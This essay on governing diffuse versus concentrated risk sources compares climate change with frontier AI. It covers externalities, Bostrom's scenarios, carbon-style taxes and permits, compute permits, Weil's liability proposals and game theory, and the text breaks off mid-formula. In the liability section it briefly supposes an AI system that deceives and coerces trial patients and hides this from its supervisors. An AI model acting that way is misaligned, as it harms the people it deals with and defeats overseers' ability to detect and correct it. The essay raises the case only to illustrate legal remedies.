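# Governing diffuse externalities and concentrated sources of risk, from climate change to frontier AI

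## What makes a source of risk diffuse or concentrated

Many activities harm people who take no part in them. A source of such harm is diffuse if it is one of very many contributors that each add a small share, as with the millions of people and firms whose greenhouse gases warm the climate. It is concentrated if it is one of a few identifiable producers that could each cause a large share, as with nuclear reactors that could have an accident.

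Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to classify as either a diffuse or a concentrated source of risk. A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, but a very large number of businesses and individuals use them. Whether a government should treat AI more like carbon emissions or more like nuclear reactors depends partly on which of these groups one considers the source of the risk, and on how long only a few companies control the most capable models.

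### Externalities, public goods and free riding

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. For example, a wood stove warms its owner's house but also sends smoke to the neighbours. Because the owner pays for the wood but not for the neighbours' discomfort, he burns more than he would if he paid for both. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) applies the idea to AI, arguing that organisations that build AI systems do not bear the cost of the diffuse harm these may do to society, for instance by manipulating what people read, and so have little reason to install adequate safeguards. "Diffuse" in his usage describes the people who suffer the harm, so a diffuse harm can still come from a single company.

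Many people can use a public good at once without using it up, and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, including those who paid nothing towards it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues place a stable climate in this category and argue that AI safety may belong there too. A company pays the whole cost of a safety measure, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so a market may supply too little safety.

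A free rider benefits from other people's restraint without exercising any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of a group of drivers who could each pay a bit more for a cleaner car. If they all paid, they would all breathe better air. But one driver's payment changes the air too little for anyone to notice, so each driver does better by keeping the money and letting the others pay.

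David Hume had argued by 1740 that cooperation is harder in larger groups, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly agree on such a plan, and each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea into a general theory of groups in 1965.

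Hume's two neighbours are fewer than his thousand, and each of them also does half the work and can see whether the other has turned up.

### Four meanings of "diffuse"

When people call a risk diffuse, they may mean that it has many sources, that each source does little harm, that nobody can trace the harm to whoever caused it, or that they are counting sources at the stage of the supply chain with the most actors. All four apply to climate change, which is probably why one word covers them, but only some apply in other cases.

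The number of sources determines how much work it takes to find and inspect them, and the harm each one can do determines how much it matters if an inspector misses one. An agency responsible for a dozen reactors can and must visit all of them. If it were responsible for ten million wood stoves, it could visit hardly any, but overlooking a few would matter little.

Whether harm can be traced to its source is a separate question from how many sources there are. Pollution law distinguishes a point source, which discharges from an identifiable outlet such as a factory pipe, from a nonpoint source such as farm runoff, which has no outlet where it can be metered. If algae choke a lake with only three farms around it, it may still be impossible to establish whose fertiliser fed the algae. There are millions of drivers, yet after a collision the police can usually work out which car hit which. Harm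 from AI may turn out to be harder to trace than the small number of leading companies would suggest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this difficulty as the "many hands problem" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own in software. Several companies, and the tools each of them supplies, shape what an agent does, so no single company is plainly answerable for it.

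Whether a source of risk is diffuse or concentrated can depend on the stage of the supply chain at which it is counted. Cars emit carbon dioxide through millions of tailpipes, but their fuel comes from far fewer refineries. This makes upstream regulation possible, in which a duty is placed on the few firms early in a supply chain so that it reaches the many users further along.

Measuring harm upstream helps only to the extent that upstream firms determine how much harm there will be. Regulators can count carbon dioxide at the refinery because the carbon in a litre of petrol determines almost exactly how much carbon dioxide burning it emits. Nitrogen oxide emissions depend heavily on the engine and the equipment that cleans its exhaust, so regulators have to look at the car.

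AI has a similar chain. A few firms make the specialised chips, and they depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Developers use large numbers of these chips to train models. Deployers build the models into products and services that people use. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. This takes a great deal of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

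According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), most work on AI governance has looked at frontier developers partly because they need so much computing, and the narrow supply chain for it gives governments choke points. The same work describes deployment as much less concentrated. Turning a model into an agent takes extra software, a platform and some customisation, none of which needs a large training run, so a great many deployers decide how the risk of agents reaches the public. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) expect any harm to occur first in the hospital or factory that uses the system.

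How much of the risk from a frontier model comes from its developer seems to depend on the harm. A model that can plan an attack on a power grid acquired most of that ability in training, before anyone deployed it. But if a clinic relies on a model's summaries without checking them, the clinic has added most of the danger. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divided responsibility in roughly this way, assigning most of it to developers of general-purpose models and to governance actors, but for many risks also giving deployers, infrastructure providers and users a moderate to high share. These are opinions about who ought to act, and they do not measure where harm has arisen.

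### Number of sources against harm per source

Of the four properties, the number of sources and the harm each can do most distinguish climate change from nuclear accidents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what happens when each of these two varies. He asked whether some future technology might devastate civilisation by default. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. "By default" means in a world roughly like the present one: states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology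 exists, though he does not claim that one does.

Three of his scenarios fit into a table of number against harm.

| | Little harm per source | Great harm per source |
|---|---|---|
| **Few sources** | Two neighbours whose bonfires smoke out each other's gardens | A few nuclear sites; a few frontier developers; Bostrom's "safe first strike" |
| **Many sources** | Climate change; Bostrom's "worse global warming" | Bostrom's "easy nukes" |

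"Worse global warming" is Bostrom's thought experiment in which the climate responds several times more strongly to greenhouse gases than it does in reality, so that the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Nobody in this scenario can do great damage alone, but nearly everyone has a reason to do a little. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income, and that ruins civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. But dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a government can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who slip through.

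In his "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom supposes that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost nobody would want to, but the outcome does not depend on what most people do. If each of $N$ people who hold a weapon has an independent chance $p$ of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, this is about 1 in 200,000 with five holders and 63 per cent with a million. Punishment would come too late to save a city and would not deter everyone, so the authorities would have to catch every would-be attacker beforehand. Bostrom concludes that only very intensive surveillance could do this.

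How many people count as "many" depends on the damage each could do. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if building one bomb took five semi-skilled people a year. If the same team could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to last only a few more years. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the remedy.

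A risk with few sources can also be serious. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, only two superpowers have nuclear weapons, but whichever attacks first survives more or less intact, so fear alone could push either of them to attack. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might one day create such incentives. He also describes a milder version that is perhaps closer to the worry about frontier developers. If the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have wanted to wait. But they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. In this case, rivalry leads each side to accept a risk to everyone, even though neither wants a catastrophe.

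Bostrom has a separate category for technologies with a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Even people who cooperated perfectly would mistakenly think these technologies were safe and go ahead with them, so the number of sources matters little for this kind of risk.

Frontier developers belong in the cell for few sources and great harm only while few parties have models that could do great harm. If a dangerous model became open-weight, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter its parameters, the number of people who held it would grow with every download, while the damage each could do would stay much the same. AI would then move straight down the right-hand column of the table, towards "easy nukes". It would still differ from climate change, in which each source does little harm. It would therefore be a mistake for governments to manage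 capabilities that are dangerous in one person's hands as they manage emissions, by measuring, charging and correcting over decades, although people sometimes take the spread of AI as a reason to do so.

Some AI harms resemble those of climate change. Millions of machine-written posts, for example, may slowly degrade public debate although no single post matters. An article in the magazine Resources also compares AI to climate change because both are global, both may do irreversible damage, and even a small chance of catastrophe justifies action. The worst dangers of AI, according to the article, are likely to come within years, and those of climate change over decades or centuries. These similarities all concern the damage and don't establish how many parties would have to change their behaviour to prevent it.

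A source of risk might take some time to become diffuse. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and expertise, so that only a small group can use it for several years. Screening that group's members would then noticeably reduce the risk and give governments a chance to prepare for wider access.

### The dispute over how concentrated AI is

Writers on AI disagree about whether it is in such a period now. In a thread that Tom Dlal opened on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024 to mark the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, one contributor called AI "a heavily concentrated industry", with a handful of leading laboratories all in one country, and thought that pausing them for a while would not be very hard. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) also says that a small number of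 private companies make the main decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, counts universities, states and open-source communities as well as companies, and calls the number of actors "large and growing" and the barriers to entry low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI development involves more diverse actors than climate change does, but gives no count to support this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that the ability to develop AI spreads too fast, and to actors too hard for the state to see, for any regime to cover all of it, but that governing the frontier alone may be achievable. To some extent these writers are counting actors at different stages of the chain. They still disagree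 about whether dangerous capabilities will stay at the frontier long enough for restraint there to matter, and about how much a small number of actors would help. Dasdan's own rough scoring gives both sides some reason to doubt that the number of actors matters much, since it rates nuclear rivalry, which has few actors, as hard to solve as climate change.

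## Which policy tools suit many sources and which suit few: the economic theory

To make people bear the costs they impose on others, a regulator or court must observe what each source emits, what equipment it uses, how much pollution has built up in an area, or what harm has occurred. The number of sources affects which of these they can afford to observe.

| Tool | What someone must observe | Main difficulty |
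|---|---|---|
| Emission tax | Each source's emissions, and the damage from one more unit | Metering a very large number of sources |
| Tradable permits | Each source's emissions | Choosing the total; finding enough traders for a market |
| Technical standard or licence | Each source's equipment and practices | Knowing which practices make the activity safe |
| Ambient tax | Total pollution in an area | Each polluter's bill depends on everyone else |
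| Upstream regulation | An input that a few suppliers sell | The input may be a poor guide to the harm |
| Liability | The harm and who caused it | The firm may be unable to pay |

### Taxes, permits and standards

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a government could correct an externality by taxing it. Suppose each tonne of a pollutant does $50 of damage. A firm taxed $50 a tonne will make every cut that costs it less than $50 a tonne and none that costs more. The regulator doesn't need to know what those cuts are, but it needs a meter on each source and a reasonably accurate estimate of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if the estimate is too low, part of the externality remains unpriced.

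An emission tax works without anyone tracing a particular harm to a particular polluter, so it suits climate change well. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that economists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate damage, but nobody can link a given flood to a given tonne. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because it is hard to estimate how much one decision at an AI company adds to the risk, but investigators can probably find out whose system caused a harm.

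With tradable permits, the regulator caps total pollution and issues permits that add up to the cap. Firms that can cut cheaply sell permits to firms that can't. The regulator must measure the same emissions as it would for a tax. Trading also requires a working market, which is a problem if there are only a few firms, because one could buy up permits to keep a rival out.

If the regulator knew what every cut would cost, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the two come apart when it is unsure about costs. Suppose that, near the level of pollution the regulator is aiming for, the marginal cost of cutting (what the next tonne costs to cut) and the marginal benefit (the damage that cutting it avoids) both follow straight lines. Society's expected gain from using a tax instead of a cap is then

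$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2(\gamma - \beta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, $\gamma$ is how steeply the marginal cost rises as firms cut more, and $\beta$ is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. The tax is better if $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, and the cap is better if $\beta$ is larger. A bigger error about costs makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which tool is better. Errors about the damage don't affect the comparison unless they are correlated with errors about the cost.

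For example, suppose the regulator sets a tax of $50 a tonne because it expects the last tonne it wants firms to cut to cost $50 and to avoid $50 of damage. Cutting turns out to cost $10 a tonne more than it expected. If the marginal cost rises by $2 with each tonne cut, firms will stop 5 tonnes short of the target and save $275 compared with meeting it under a cap. If the marginal damage rises by 50 cents with each tonne emitted, the 5 extra tonnes cause $256.25 of damage, so society is $18.75 better off with the tax than with the cap. If the marginal damage rises by $8 a tonne, they cause $350 of damage, and society is $75 worse off with the tax.

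One year's emissions of carbon dioxide add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so each tonne emitted that year does about the same damage as the last. This is the usual economic argument for taxing carbon. But if there is a catastrophic threshold, damage rises very steeply near it, as when a river reaches the top of a levee, and a small overshoot is ruinous. The regulator should then fix the quantity and accept that staying under it may cost more than anyone expected. Weitzman's formula assumes that marginal costs and benefits are straight lines, so near such a threshold it shows only which policy is better, not by how much. A limit helps only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is and can measure whatever goes over it.

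*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the comparison of slopes to several governments that act strategically and are affected by one another's pollution. As long as their uncertainties are independent, each does best by comparing the slopes of its own costs and benefits.

A tax or a permit is little use for a nuclear reactor, because there is almost nothing to meter until an accident happens. A technical standard or a licence lets the regulator act beforehand, by inspecting the equipment and how people run it. Inspections are affordable for a few dozen sites. A standard can also work for millions of sources if a factory builds the safeguard in, as carmakers do with catalytic converters. But a standard requires the same precaution of everyone, including firms that know a cheaper one, and gives nobody a reason to exceed it. It also requires someone to know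 which precautions work. Weil thinks engineers know this about reactors but not about AI systems of arbitrarily high capability, for which he sees no rule short of a ban that would guarantee safety.

### Taxing a group for its total pollution

Regulators can't measure the runoff from each farm, so they can't use an ordinary emission tax. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed an ambient tax instead. The regulator measures the total pollution in a lake and charges each farm around it for that total, at a rate equal to the marginal damage. If a farm lets another kilogram of fertiliser run off, its bill rises by the damage that kilogram does, so it has the same reason to cut runoff as under an emission tax, even though nobody knows how much it released.

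The bills are another matter. Suppose each kilogram does $10 of damage and each farm, having responded to the tax, still releases 100 kilograms.

| | 3 farms | 3,000 farms |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Each farm's bill under an emission tax | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each farm's bill under an ambient tax | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Revenue from the ambient tax | $9,000 | $9 billion |
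| Change in each farm's bill if rain raises the reading by 1% | $30 | $30,000 |

Since every farm pays for all the damage, the revenue is the damage multiplied by the number of farms. Three farms could perhaps afford this, but with 3,000, the state would have to give nearly all the money back, for instance as a fixed payment to each farm or by charging only for pollution above a target. Fixed refunds don't remove the risk from the weather, and a wet spring could cost a farm thirty times the damage from its own runoff.

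In a large group, farmers may also doubt that their own runoff affects the reading. If one of 3,000 farms doubled its runoff, the total would rise by 0.03 per cent, far less than a shower of rain can add. In principle the farmer still pays $10 for each kilogram, but the charge will influence him only if he believes this, and he sees little evidence of it.

Economists have narrowed some of these objections and added others. *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden* finds that firms may pay less under an ambient tax than under individual emission taxes if they anticipate how the regulator will adjust the rate in response to their actions. *Ambient Pollution Control* (2023), a textbook chapter, shows that when weather makes pollution unpredictable, a uniform ambient tax is fully efficient only if each additional unit of pollution does the same damage. If marginal damage rises,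 as it would near a threshold, the uniform tax is second-best.

All of this assumes that each farm maximises its own profit. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, asked what happens if the farms agree to maximise their joint profit. Three cooperating farms will treat another kilogram as costing $30, because it adds $10 to each of their bills. At the original rate they would therefore cut too much. The right rate is the marginal damage divided by the number of polluters, which is $3.33 for three farms and a third of a cent for 3,000. At that rate each farm pays $1,000, as it would under an emission tax, and the inflated revenue and most of the risk from the weather disappear.

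Efficiency requires a lower rate for cooperative groups, but a regulator usually can't tell whether farmers are cooperating. If it offers only ambient taxes, uncooperative groups will claim the lower rate too. Any set of ambient taxes that leads groups to reveal whether they cooperate has to charge the cooperative ones at least as much as the others. The regulator therefore has to settle for a compromise rate that is too high for some groups and too low for others.

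Millock and Salanié propose letting each group choose between a low ambient tax and an ordinary emission tax with a meter on every farm. In their simplest case, cooperative groups choose the ambient tax and uncooperative groups choose the emission tax. Everyone then pollutes the efficient amount, and the only waste is the cost of metering the uncooperative groups.

Small numbers presumably make cooperation easier, but Millock and Salanié also describe an association of more than 400 chemical plants, on an industrial estate at Ankleshwar in Gujarat, that used small fees and fines to get its members to clean up. The plants were close together and shared a reputation, so their number alone would have been a poor predictor of whether they could cooperate.

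An ambient tax may reduce pollution without anyone ever paying it. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models a regulator that gives farmers a chance to meet a target voluntarily and imposes the tax only if they miss it. The threat alone can lead farmers to make the lowest-cost set of cuts. But if the tax applies only to future pollution, other stable outcomes are possible, in which the group misses the target or some farmers meet it by cutting more while others free-ride. A tax that also covers the period of the failure can rule these out. Such a threat works only if the regulator could learn enough about the farms to set the right rate, and the farmers believe it would. Laboratory experiments with ambient taxes on small groups have since had mixed results.

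### Moving the duty upstream

Unlike an ambient tax, upstream regulation reduces the number of parties to be regulated, because it places the duty on the firms that supply the sources. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach calculated in 2009 that the United States could tax about 80 per cent of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, most of them coal mines, oil refineries and natural gas processors. Those firms would pass the tax on in the price of fuel, and hundreds of millions of drivers and householders would each decide how to respond, without anyone having to inspect them.

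The tax has to allow for the few cases where the carbon in fuel doesn't end up in the air. If a power station captures its emissions, the government has to refund the tax, or the operator has no reason to capture them.

Training compute looks like a promising place for an upstream duty on AI. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that large amounts of compute are easy to detect and count, especially because the chip supply chain is narrow. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal duties for the cloud companies that rent out computing, so that these companies help governments verify what developers are doing. Engineers have done less to establish whether chips could report on their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and remarks that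 policy proposals have invoked such mechanisms largely without examining the engineering.

These proposals mostly concern how well a government can monitor compute. But the case for compute permits depends on whether measuring compute helps a government estimate harm, as measuring the carbon in petrol does.

### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Liability works through courts rather than a regulator. After harm occurs, a court finds out who caused it and makes them pay, and firms that expect this take care in advance. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out when to rely on liability and when to rely on safety rules. Liability works better if firms know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them. Rules work better if firms couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or if victims might never sue, perhaps because the harm takes decades to appear or has too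 many possible causes.

A firm that can't pay for the full harm it may cause is judgment-proof. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would turn down a $50 million safety measure that would remove the whole risk, even though the measure would leave society $950 million better off. It would also be indifferent to whether the possible harm was $1 trillion or $5 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

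Liability therefore works better when a few rich firms create the risk than when many poor ones do. A company with $500 billion would face an expected loss of $500 million, half the true cost. A start-up with $10 million would face an expected loss of $10,000. If a dangerous capability spread from large companies to start-ups, the threat of a lawsuit would lose nearly all its deterrent effect, even if courts could trace every harm perfectly. These figures somewhat overstate how well liability deters large companies, however. Much of an AI company's wealth may be the value of its shares, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court reached a verdict.

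### Would compute permits track the risk?

Writing for the World Economic Forum in 2026, Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, combines a cap on compute with a correction for risk. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, multiplied by a number that depends on independent evaluations of their safeguards and of how easily people could misuse their models. With a multiplier of 0.8, a developer would need permits for 80 per cent of its compute, and with 1.5 it would need permits for half as much again. Developers could trade permits. Random audits and escalating penalties would catch cheats, and the money from auctioning permits could pay for auditors in countries that have none. (The similarly named *AI Cap-and-Trade*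 (2026) is about making AI more efficient and accessible, a different purpose.)

Christoph takes the European Union's carbon market as his model. It began with too many permits, and the price collapsed before regulators tightened the cap. He reports that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, but he doesn't separate the effect of the permits from that of cheaper renewable power and other causes.

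The analogy between carbon permits and compute permits is weakest in the unit being measured. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the same amount of training compute can produce a model that helps design pathogens or one that makes video clips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", less direct than a model's capabilities, and argues that it shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The paper does support using compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A permit system goes beyond that use, since a developer that runs out of permits has to stop training.

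Christoph writes that compute is not harm, and he uses the risk multiplier to address this. But he argued for regulating compute partly on the grounds that judging a model's capabilities is subjective, while compute is a physical quantity that anyone can verify. If the multiplier tracks risk, the permit is only as objective as the evaluation used to set the multiplier. Developers also need permits before they train, when there is no model to test. A regulator could base the multiplier on the developer's security and previous models, then settle the difference afterwards. That would probably work for gradual improvements but fail for the surprising jumps in capability that people worry about most.

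Other regulators use rough measures of risk. International rules called the Basel accords require banks to hold more capital against assets that are more likely to lose money, using risk weights that are also estimates. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) builds a similar measure for AI by multiplying a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy, such as its access to tools and networks, and one for how far its deployment reaches. A coordinator would rescore the model whenever its reach changed, and a highly capable model would never score zero for reach, even in a sealed test environment.

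This improves on counting FLOP but has two weaknesses as a measure of catastrophic risk. First, it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system anyone has seen, so an unchanged model's score would drop as newer systems overtook it, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before. Second, there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the weights against, whereas banking supervisors can compare their risk weights with a long record of bad loans.

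Permits also limit total compute, which is the wrong quantity to limit if the danger lies in a single very capable model. A cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP allows ten runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP each, or one run ten times as large. Trade could easily lead to the single large run if the richest developer buys the others' permits. This wouldn't matter for carbon, because the harm depends only on total emissions. More generally, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between permits reflects the expected benefit of controlling each good. Weitzman's argument about thresholds would thus be a better argument for a ceiling on each run than for a market in compute. A regulator could add such a ceiling to Christoph's scheme, or make the multiplier rise with the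 size of the run, but stricter versions of either rule would leave less room for trade.

Developers might also split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold, a problem Christoph lists as unsolved. Random audits would deter hidden runs only if the fines were heavy. If a company gains $100 million by hiding a run and audits catch one hidden run in ten, the fine has to be more than $1 billion to deter this. But because there are only a few developers to watch, a regulator could audit every large run.

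Christoph's best defence is that an imperfect price is better than none, which is often true of pollution. Segerson and Wu describe the trade-off for farms, where a tax on inputs such as fertiliser is cheaper to run than a tax on runoff but doesn't reach the target at the lowest cost. Whether the argument holds for AI depends on what developers do when compute becomes expensive. Society gains if they train fewer dangerous models. But if they get the same capabilities from better algorithms and data, the permits will have raised costs and made compute a less reliable guide to risk.

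### Would liability track the risk?

Weil's proposal starts from the harm and works back to the risk. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until there are proper regulations. Weil wants liability to be central, and proposes strict liability, punitive damages for risks too large to insure, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still defending all three in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

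Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret this narrowly.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew the tests weren't good enough. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers can't escape liability by showing that they were careful, and Weil thinks frontier developers shouldn't be able to either.

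Strict liability alone runs into Shavell's problem, because nobody can collect $1 trillion from a bankrupt company. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

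If the estimate is right, there will be about 500 such near misses for every catastrophe, and 500 payments of $2 billion add up to the $1 trillion that no court could collect at once. The scheme depends on having enough near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could insure, but if there are 10, they can cover only ten times that sum. For a company that can pay at most $10 billion, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as governments do for drugs.

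A court can measure the patients' injuries fairly well, but the 0.2 per cent is a guess about something that didn't happen. Any error in that guess changes the award. At 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages would be $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has better evidence for its estimate than a regulator does because it has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation because it seems to avoid estimating the risk. But a jury has to name a figure, while a licensing agency only has to decide whether the risk is above some acceptable level.

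Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would have the damages formula give heavy weight to how closely preventing a small failure is linked to preventing a catastrophe, so that companies pay most for failures where the link is strongest. This correction is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate the strength of the link, a second quantity that nobody has observed.

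American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil answers that state courts have the power to change these rules and that legislatures could do it sooner. He prefers legislation because companies respond to the liability they expect and can't wait decades for case law to establish it.

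The most common economic objection to strict liability is that it would slow useful innovation. Weil answers that it would do so only where the expected harm rivals the benefit, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries that because companies pass on the cost of their liability insurance, the people strict liability is meant to protect could lose more than they gain in safety. His argument seems strongest for ordinary injuries, which people can insure against themselves. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would overwhelm their insurers too.

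Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for a model's risk from the day of deployment, before any accident. The insurer would have to estimate the risk to set a premium, and a developer that could neither find a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't deploy. At present, insurers seem more inclined to withdraw. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If insurers wouldn't cover frontier models at any price, Weil's requirement would in effect bar every developer that couldn't insure itself from deploying them. He might accept that result for the most dangerous models, but it would come from insurers' reluctance rather than any measurement of risk. Weil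 and Arnold argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone doesn't make companies bear the costs they cause, so repealing the liability and keeping the insurance wouldn't help.

Some harms lie outside any such scheme. If a company releases an open-weight model that helps its competitors catch up, and one of them then rushes out a dangerous system, Weil doesn't think a court could hold the first company responsible, even though its release made the harm more likely. Courts can also do little about a government that builds AI itself, or a developer whose assets are all abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

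## When few actors cooperate and when they do not: the game theory

Taxes, permits and court judgments all need a government to enforce them. No government can compel both the United States and China, so a treaty between them on AI would have to be a self-enforcing agreement, which members keep without outside compulsion and do not gain by leaving. AI companies face a similar problem wherever the law lets them choose how careful to be. Game theory only partly supports the intuition that five parties could keep such an agreement more easily than two hundred, since cooperation can fail among three parties and succeed among two hundred.

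### Olson's groups and Hardin's objection

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, distinguished three kinds of group. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone, like a shipping company that builds a lighthouse because it owns most of the boats in the harbour. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice whether others contribute. They may or may not provide the good, and they need some kind of agreement to do so. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. Nobody reacts if he withholds it, so he has no reason to make it. Olson thought a latent group would act only if something rewarded or punished its members individually.

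Olson gives several reasons why larger groups are worse at providing collective goods. Each member receives a smaller share of what his own contribution achieves, a small subset is less likely to gain enough from the good to provide it alone, and larger groups are harder to organise. He also cites a study of a large bank, in which the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average and those that didn't had 14. This is weak evidence, because the bank deliberately kept its committees small when it wanted action.

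The political theorist Russell Hardin objected in 1982 that group size itself is not what matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes a group of $n$ members in which as few as $k$ would benefit from providing the good without help from the rest. If $k$ is 1, the group is privileged even if it has a million members. If six farmers need a dam that they can afford only if all six pay, $k$ is 6 and the group may fail although it is small. Hardin adds that the $k$ contributors have little leverage over the free riders, because stopping work to punish them would also harm the contributors.

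Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that the effect of group size depends on whether a good costs more to provide for a larger group. Suppose a university department asks its staff to buy shared computer terminals at $500 each, and needs as many terminals as it has members. In a department of ten, each terminal provides a tenth of the access everyone wants, so a member would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy one. In a department of 100, she would have to value it at more than $50,000. But reporting a power cut takes one phone call however many homes lose power, and somebody nearly always makes it. If one person in a hundred would provide such a good alone, the chance that a group contains at least one such person is about 10 per cent with ten members, 63 per cent with 100, and close to certainty with 1,000.

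AI safety includes both kinds of goods. A method for testing models costs the same to invent however many companies use it, so more companies could mean more inventors. Restraint, however, imposes a separate cost on each company that holds a model back.

### When a threat to punish is credible

The economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries can sustain restraint of this kind. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), each of $N$ identical countries either cooperates, for example by cutting pollution, or defects. If $z$ countries cooperate, a defector and a cooperator receive

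$$\Pi_D(z) = bz, \qquad \Pi_C(z) = -c + dz$$

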